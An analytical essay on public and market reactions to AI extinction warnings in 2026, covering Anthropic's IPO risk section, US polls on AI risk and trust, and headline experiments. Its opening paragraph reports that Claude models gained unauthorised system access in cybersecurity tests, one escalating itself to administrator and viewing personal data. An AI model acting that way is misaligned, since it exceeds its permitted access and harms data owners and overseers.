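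Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Anthropic discloses there that four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, made itself an administrator and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

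Mills considers these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and is otherwise written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since Mills compares the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's staff believe. The phrase "could pose" is compatible with a chance of one in a million, whereas Hubinger had put the chance at more than one in ten.

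A prospectus is weak evidence that a company fears something, because companies list even remote risks in case investors later sue. But Anthropic's prospectus counts against the idea that the company was using warnings of extinction to sell shares. If it had been, it would have had little reason to discuss extinction only briefly in the document every serious investor reads.

Coxon complained in September that Anthropic was locked in a race, and in October the company told investors much the same in its prospectus. By Mowshowitz's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That makes Newport's claim that stopping would mean giving up almost nothing look doubtful. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

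In November, Amodei published principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being a fixed chance, as in a roll of "grim cosmic dice." Hubinger's single figure is compatible with that view, but we can't tell from it how much Amodei's principles would reduce the risk.

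## What do the public believe, and whom do they trust?

Within days of Coxon's resignation, pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity and whether the executives who say so mean it. Most people saw some danger, and about half thought the executives were sincere. These polls are easy to misread because their questions sound similar but measure several different attitudes.

### Polls after the warnings

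Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

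Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But much of the public's fear is about misuse rather than takeover, since 52% chose humans using AI to do harm when they had to say which worried them more, and only 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

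Other pollsters asked more directly about control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This doesn't show how likely they think a loss of control is, because people can call it very important to prevent something they think very unlikely, such as a nuclear meltdown.

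Two earlier polls found lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of people picked robots or AI when asked to choose up to three causes as the "most likely to cause human extinction".

| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
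|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% included AI |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% yes |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Importance of keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
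| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Concerned, likely and possible

Suppose ten people estimate the probability of extinction from AI at 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. They all agree that anything above 0% is possible, 3% is enough to worry about, 5% is a moderate risk, and "likely" means more than 50%.

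If a pollster asked this group about extinction, 90% would say it was possible, 70% would say they were concerned, 60% would see at least a moderate risk, and 20% would think it likely. The percentages differ only because the questions do. The group's median estimate is 7.5% and its mean is 22%, and neither can be worked out from the four poll results.

The 63% in Politico's poll is a share of people, not a probability. It would be the same whether everyone who saw a moderate risk meant 5% or 40%. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because someone might be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, meaning it would have the power to, and still think it probably won't.

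Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. A parent may be very concerned about a 1% risk to a child's life and unconcerned about a 30% chance of rain. So a person can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about human survival and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

YouGov's question also differs from the others because respondents had only three choices, so choosing one cause left less room for the rest. Democrats chose AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), but 56% of Democrats used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The AI figures therefore don't establish that Democrats were less afraid of AI. In the same poll, 3% of people chose a zombie apocalypse, so any such result probably includes a few per cent who were joking or careless.

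To measure the public's p(doom), pollsters would have to ask for the numerical probability of a defined outcome by a set date. The answer would still depend on the format, as it did when college graduates gave different estimates in percentages than in odds.

### Did the September warnings change opinion?

The gap between The Argument's 27% in June and Politico's 63% in September does not show that fear of extinction more than doubled. The Argument asked registered voters what was likely, while Politico asked all adults about degrees of risk. Those differences could account for the whole gap.

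Quinnipiac has asked more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, so its polls can show changes in opinion. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, which Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes as an 11-point rise in a year. In September, after the warnings, 53% said so. On this measure, opinion became more negative well before Coxon resigned and then changed little. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had become less positive about AI that year, before the September warnings.

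This is a weak test of the warnings, though, because the question is about daily life. Someone newly frightened of superintelligence might still find a chatbot useful for planning meals.

Questions about the pace of AI are closer to the subject, but their wording differs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for May, from a poll by The Economist and YouGov. The AP-NORC poll in late September had 64%. This looks like stability with a bump in the middle. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while the answers AP-NORC reported leave almost nobody undecided. Without the unsure, Pew's figure becomes

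63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 0.75,

or 75%, and opinion seems to have become *less* worried by September. Neither comparison is safe.

Some pollsters did report an increase in worry about AI. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, indicates a rise, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared the next day. Worry may well have grown, but it's much harder to say why. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's posts, and data centres were becoming an issue in the midterm elections. Any of these could have caused a rise between spring and late September.

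The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the centre asked mostly the same people the same questions in February–March and again in June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. But opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months, so Americans can evidently change their minds about AI quickly, at least on a local issue.

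Individual answers changed more than the totals did. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, so many people must have become more hopeful while others became less so. Annenberg could interview the same 1,241 people again to measure how much their views had changed since the summer, but it couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of everything else that happened in between. The most useful data for isolating the warning's effect would come from a poll that happened to be under way on 8 September, since people who answered on the 7th and those who answered on the 10th would differ in little besides having heard the news.

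### What do extinction headlines do to readers?

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who sees a warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain.

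Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

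The extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

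In the second experiment, however, people who read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A large distraction effect on readers therefore looks unlikely, though a small one could still exist.

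The finding is also narrower than the political argument. A person rating risks can give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, while legislatures and foundations have to divide limited time and money. Five headlines are also much less exposure than weeks of news coverage.

These studies varied the message but not the person giving it. To measure how much the messenger matters, an experimenter could show everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to an AI executive, a safety researcher who had just resigned, a university professor or a politician. Hovland and Weiss used this design in 1951 with articles on submarines, and it would suit Hubinger's sentence well. It could also test whether people respond differently when told that the speaker had given up shares. The polls rely on people's own reports of whom they trust, and people may be wrong about what persuades them.

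### Sincere but not trusted

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying" and that the sceptics are a loud minority.

The second half of that seems right, but the first goes too far. Thinking that a speaker is sincere isn't the same as agreeing with him, and it certainly isn't the same as trusting him. In Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not so much. Just 3% had a lot. If 74% distrust these leaders and about 50% think their warnings are sincere, then at least

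74 + 50 − 100 = 24

per cent must think both, assuming that the two polls describe the same public. The real overlap could be much larger.

This combination makes sense. Someone may believe that Amodei is sincerely afraid of AI and that he will keep building it anyway, which is roughly what he has said he will do. In that case, his sincerity makes him less reassuring. People may also doubt his judgement, or expect him to put investors before workers.

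Americans thought AI companies had mixed motives before the warnings. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, 78% thought the companies wanted to replace workers, 78% thought they wanted power, and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must have thought the companies wanted both power and scientific and medical advances, so much of the public doesn't share the view of critics who say that executives are either prophets or salesmen.

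Semafor reports that only 27% of adults in a Bentley University and Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

### Scientists, government and journalists

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies ranked highest, followed by AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey, and the survey's descriptions of superhuman AI could have influenced some answers. But the ranking is consistent with people preferring experts who don't sell AI.

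A warning from Bengio should therefore be more persuasive than one from Amodei, but many Americans won't hear it from Bengio directly. Survey respondents most commonly got information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Someone who trusts professors most can still learn what they think from a post on X, where Coxon and Hubinger also published their own views.

People who had never used AI and people who were *very* concerned about its long-term impact were both more likely than average to trust nobody on its safety (35% and 30%, respectively). Being worried about AI evidently doesn't ensure that people will listen to safety experts. Respondents who knew least about what AI could do were unusual in trusting company executives and engineers about as much as university and nonprofit researchers.

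Trust in politicians on AI is also low. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, wanted the government to protect children from AI but thought politicians in Washington were mostly looking after themselves. Many people seem to want the government to control AI without believing the present government will do it well. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether Washington or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third weren't sure.

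### Fearing AI and using it

Americans' use of AI has grown even as their opinion of it has worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts the share who have used at least one major AI tool at 72%, up from 50% in November 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the share who had never tried AI fell from 33% to 27% in a year, while the share answering "more harm than good" rose by 11 points.

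People can use AI and still believe it is dangerous without being hypocrites, because one customer's decision has almost no effect on the danger. A person who cancels a subscription loses a useful tool, while the company keeps its millions of other customers and goes on building. The same person can consistently want a law that slows down every company at once, just as a motorist can drive to work and vote for stricter limits on exhaust fumes.

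The AI that people fear is also different from the AI they use. Quinnipiac asked about *future* AI systems, and few people think the chatbot on their phone is about to kill them. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of voters felt they controlled technology and 20% felt it controlled them. Others have given up on influencing the outcome. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that AI will take his job, mentioned the film *Terminator* in the AP interview and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

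Users are less gloomy than non-users, but plenty of them are worried. Annenberg's summer figures are:

| AI use in the past month | Expect a negative impact on the US | Expect a positive impact | Too little regulation | Oppose nearby data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 9% | 71% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 29% | 63% | 60% |

Heavy users were evenly divided on whether AI would be good for the country, and nearly two-thirds of them wanted more regulation. The table can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether worried people avoid it. There is some reason to expect the first, since Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) note in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* that across many technologies, people tend to see the ones they find useful as safer. This may partly explain why academic AI experts in their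 study saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did.

Some people may also be acting on their doubts. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Students and office workers may just have had less to do during the June and July holidays, but the biggest rise in non-use was among people over 65 (from 25% to 34%), most of whom are retired.

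### Policy support and priority

The policies people support suggest, up to a point, that their fear is real. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, with 9% against. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

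Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Just under two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents in 2025 favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. In Politico's poll, where the other option was to keep building for the sake of the benefits, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47% chose it and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. A slowdown seems to be the most popular option, and CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

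Priority is a harder test than support, because people have to put AI ahead of other issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Extinction from AI seemed likely to 27% of voters, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI. The other 2% or so make up about a third of the voters who named AI, so most of that 6% must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

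Part of the explanation is probably that it's easy to tell a pollster "likely", and many of these people don't believe it the way they believe everyday facts. But a voter may also leave out an issue because neither party offers anything on it, and the AP-NORC results suggest that many Americans see AI that way. The "don't care" in The Argument's title is therefore too strong.

The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Fear of AI may similarly be widespread but have little effect on politics until something happens to people directly. The jump in opposition to data centres fits this. The Argument's poll also dates from early June, before the summer's break-ins and the September warnings, so the 6%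 may be out of date.
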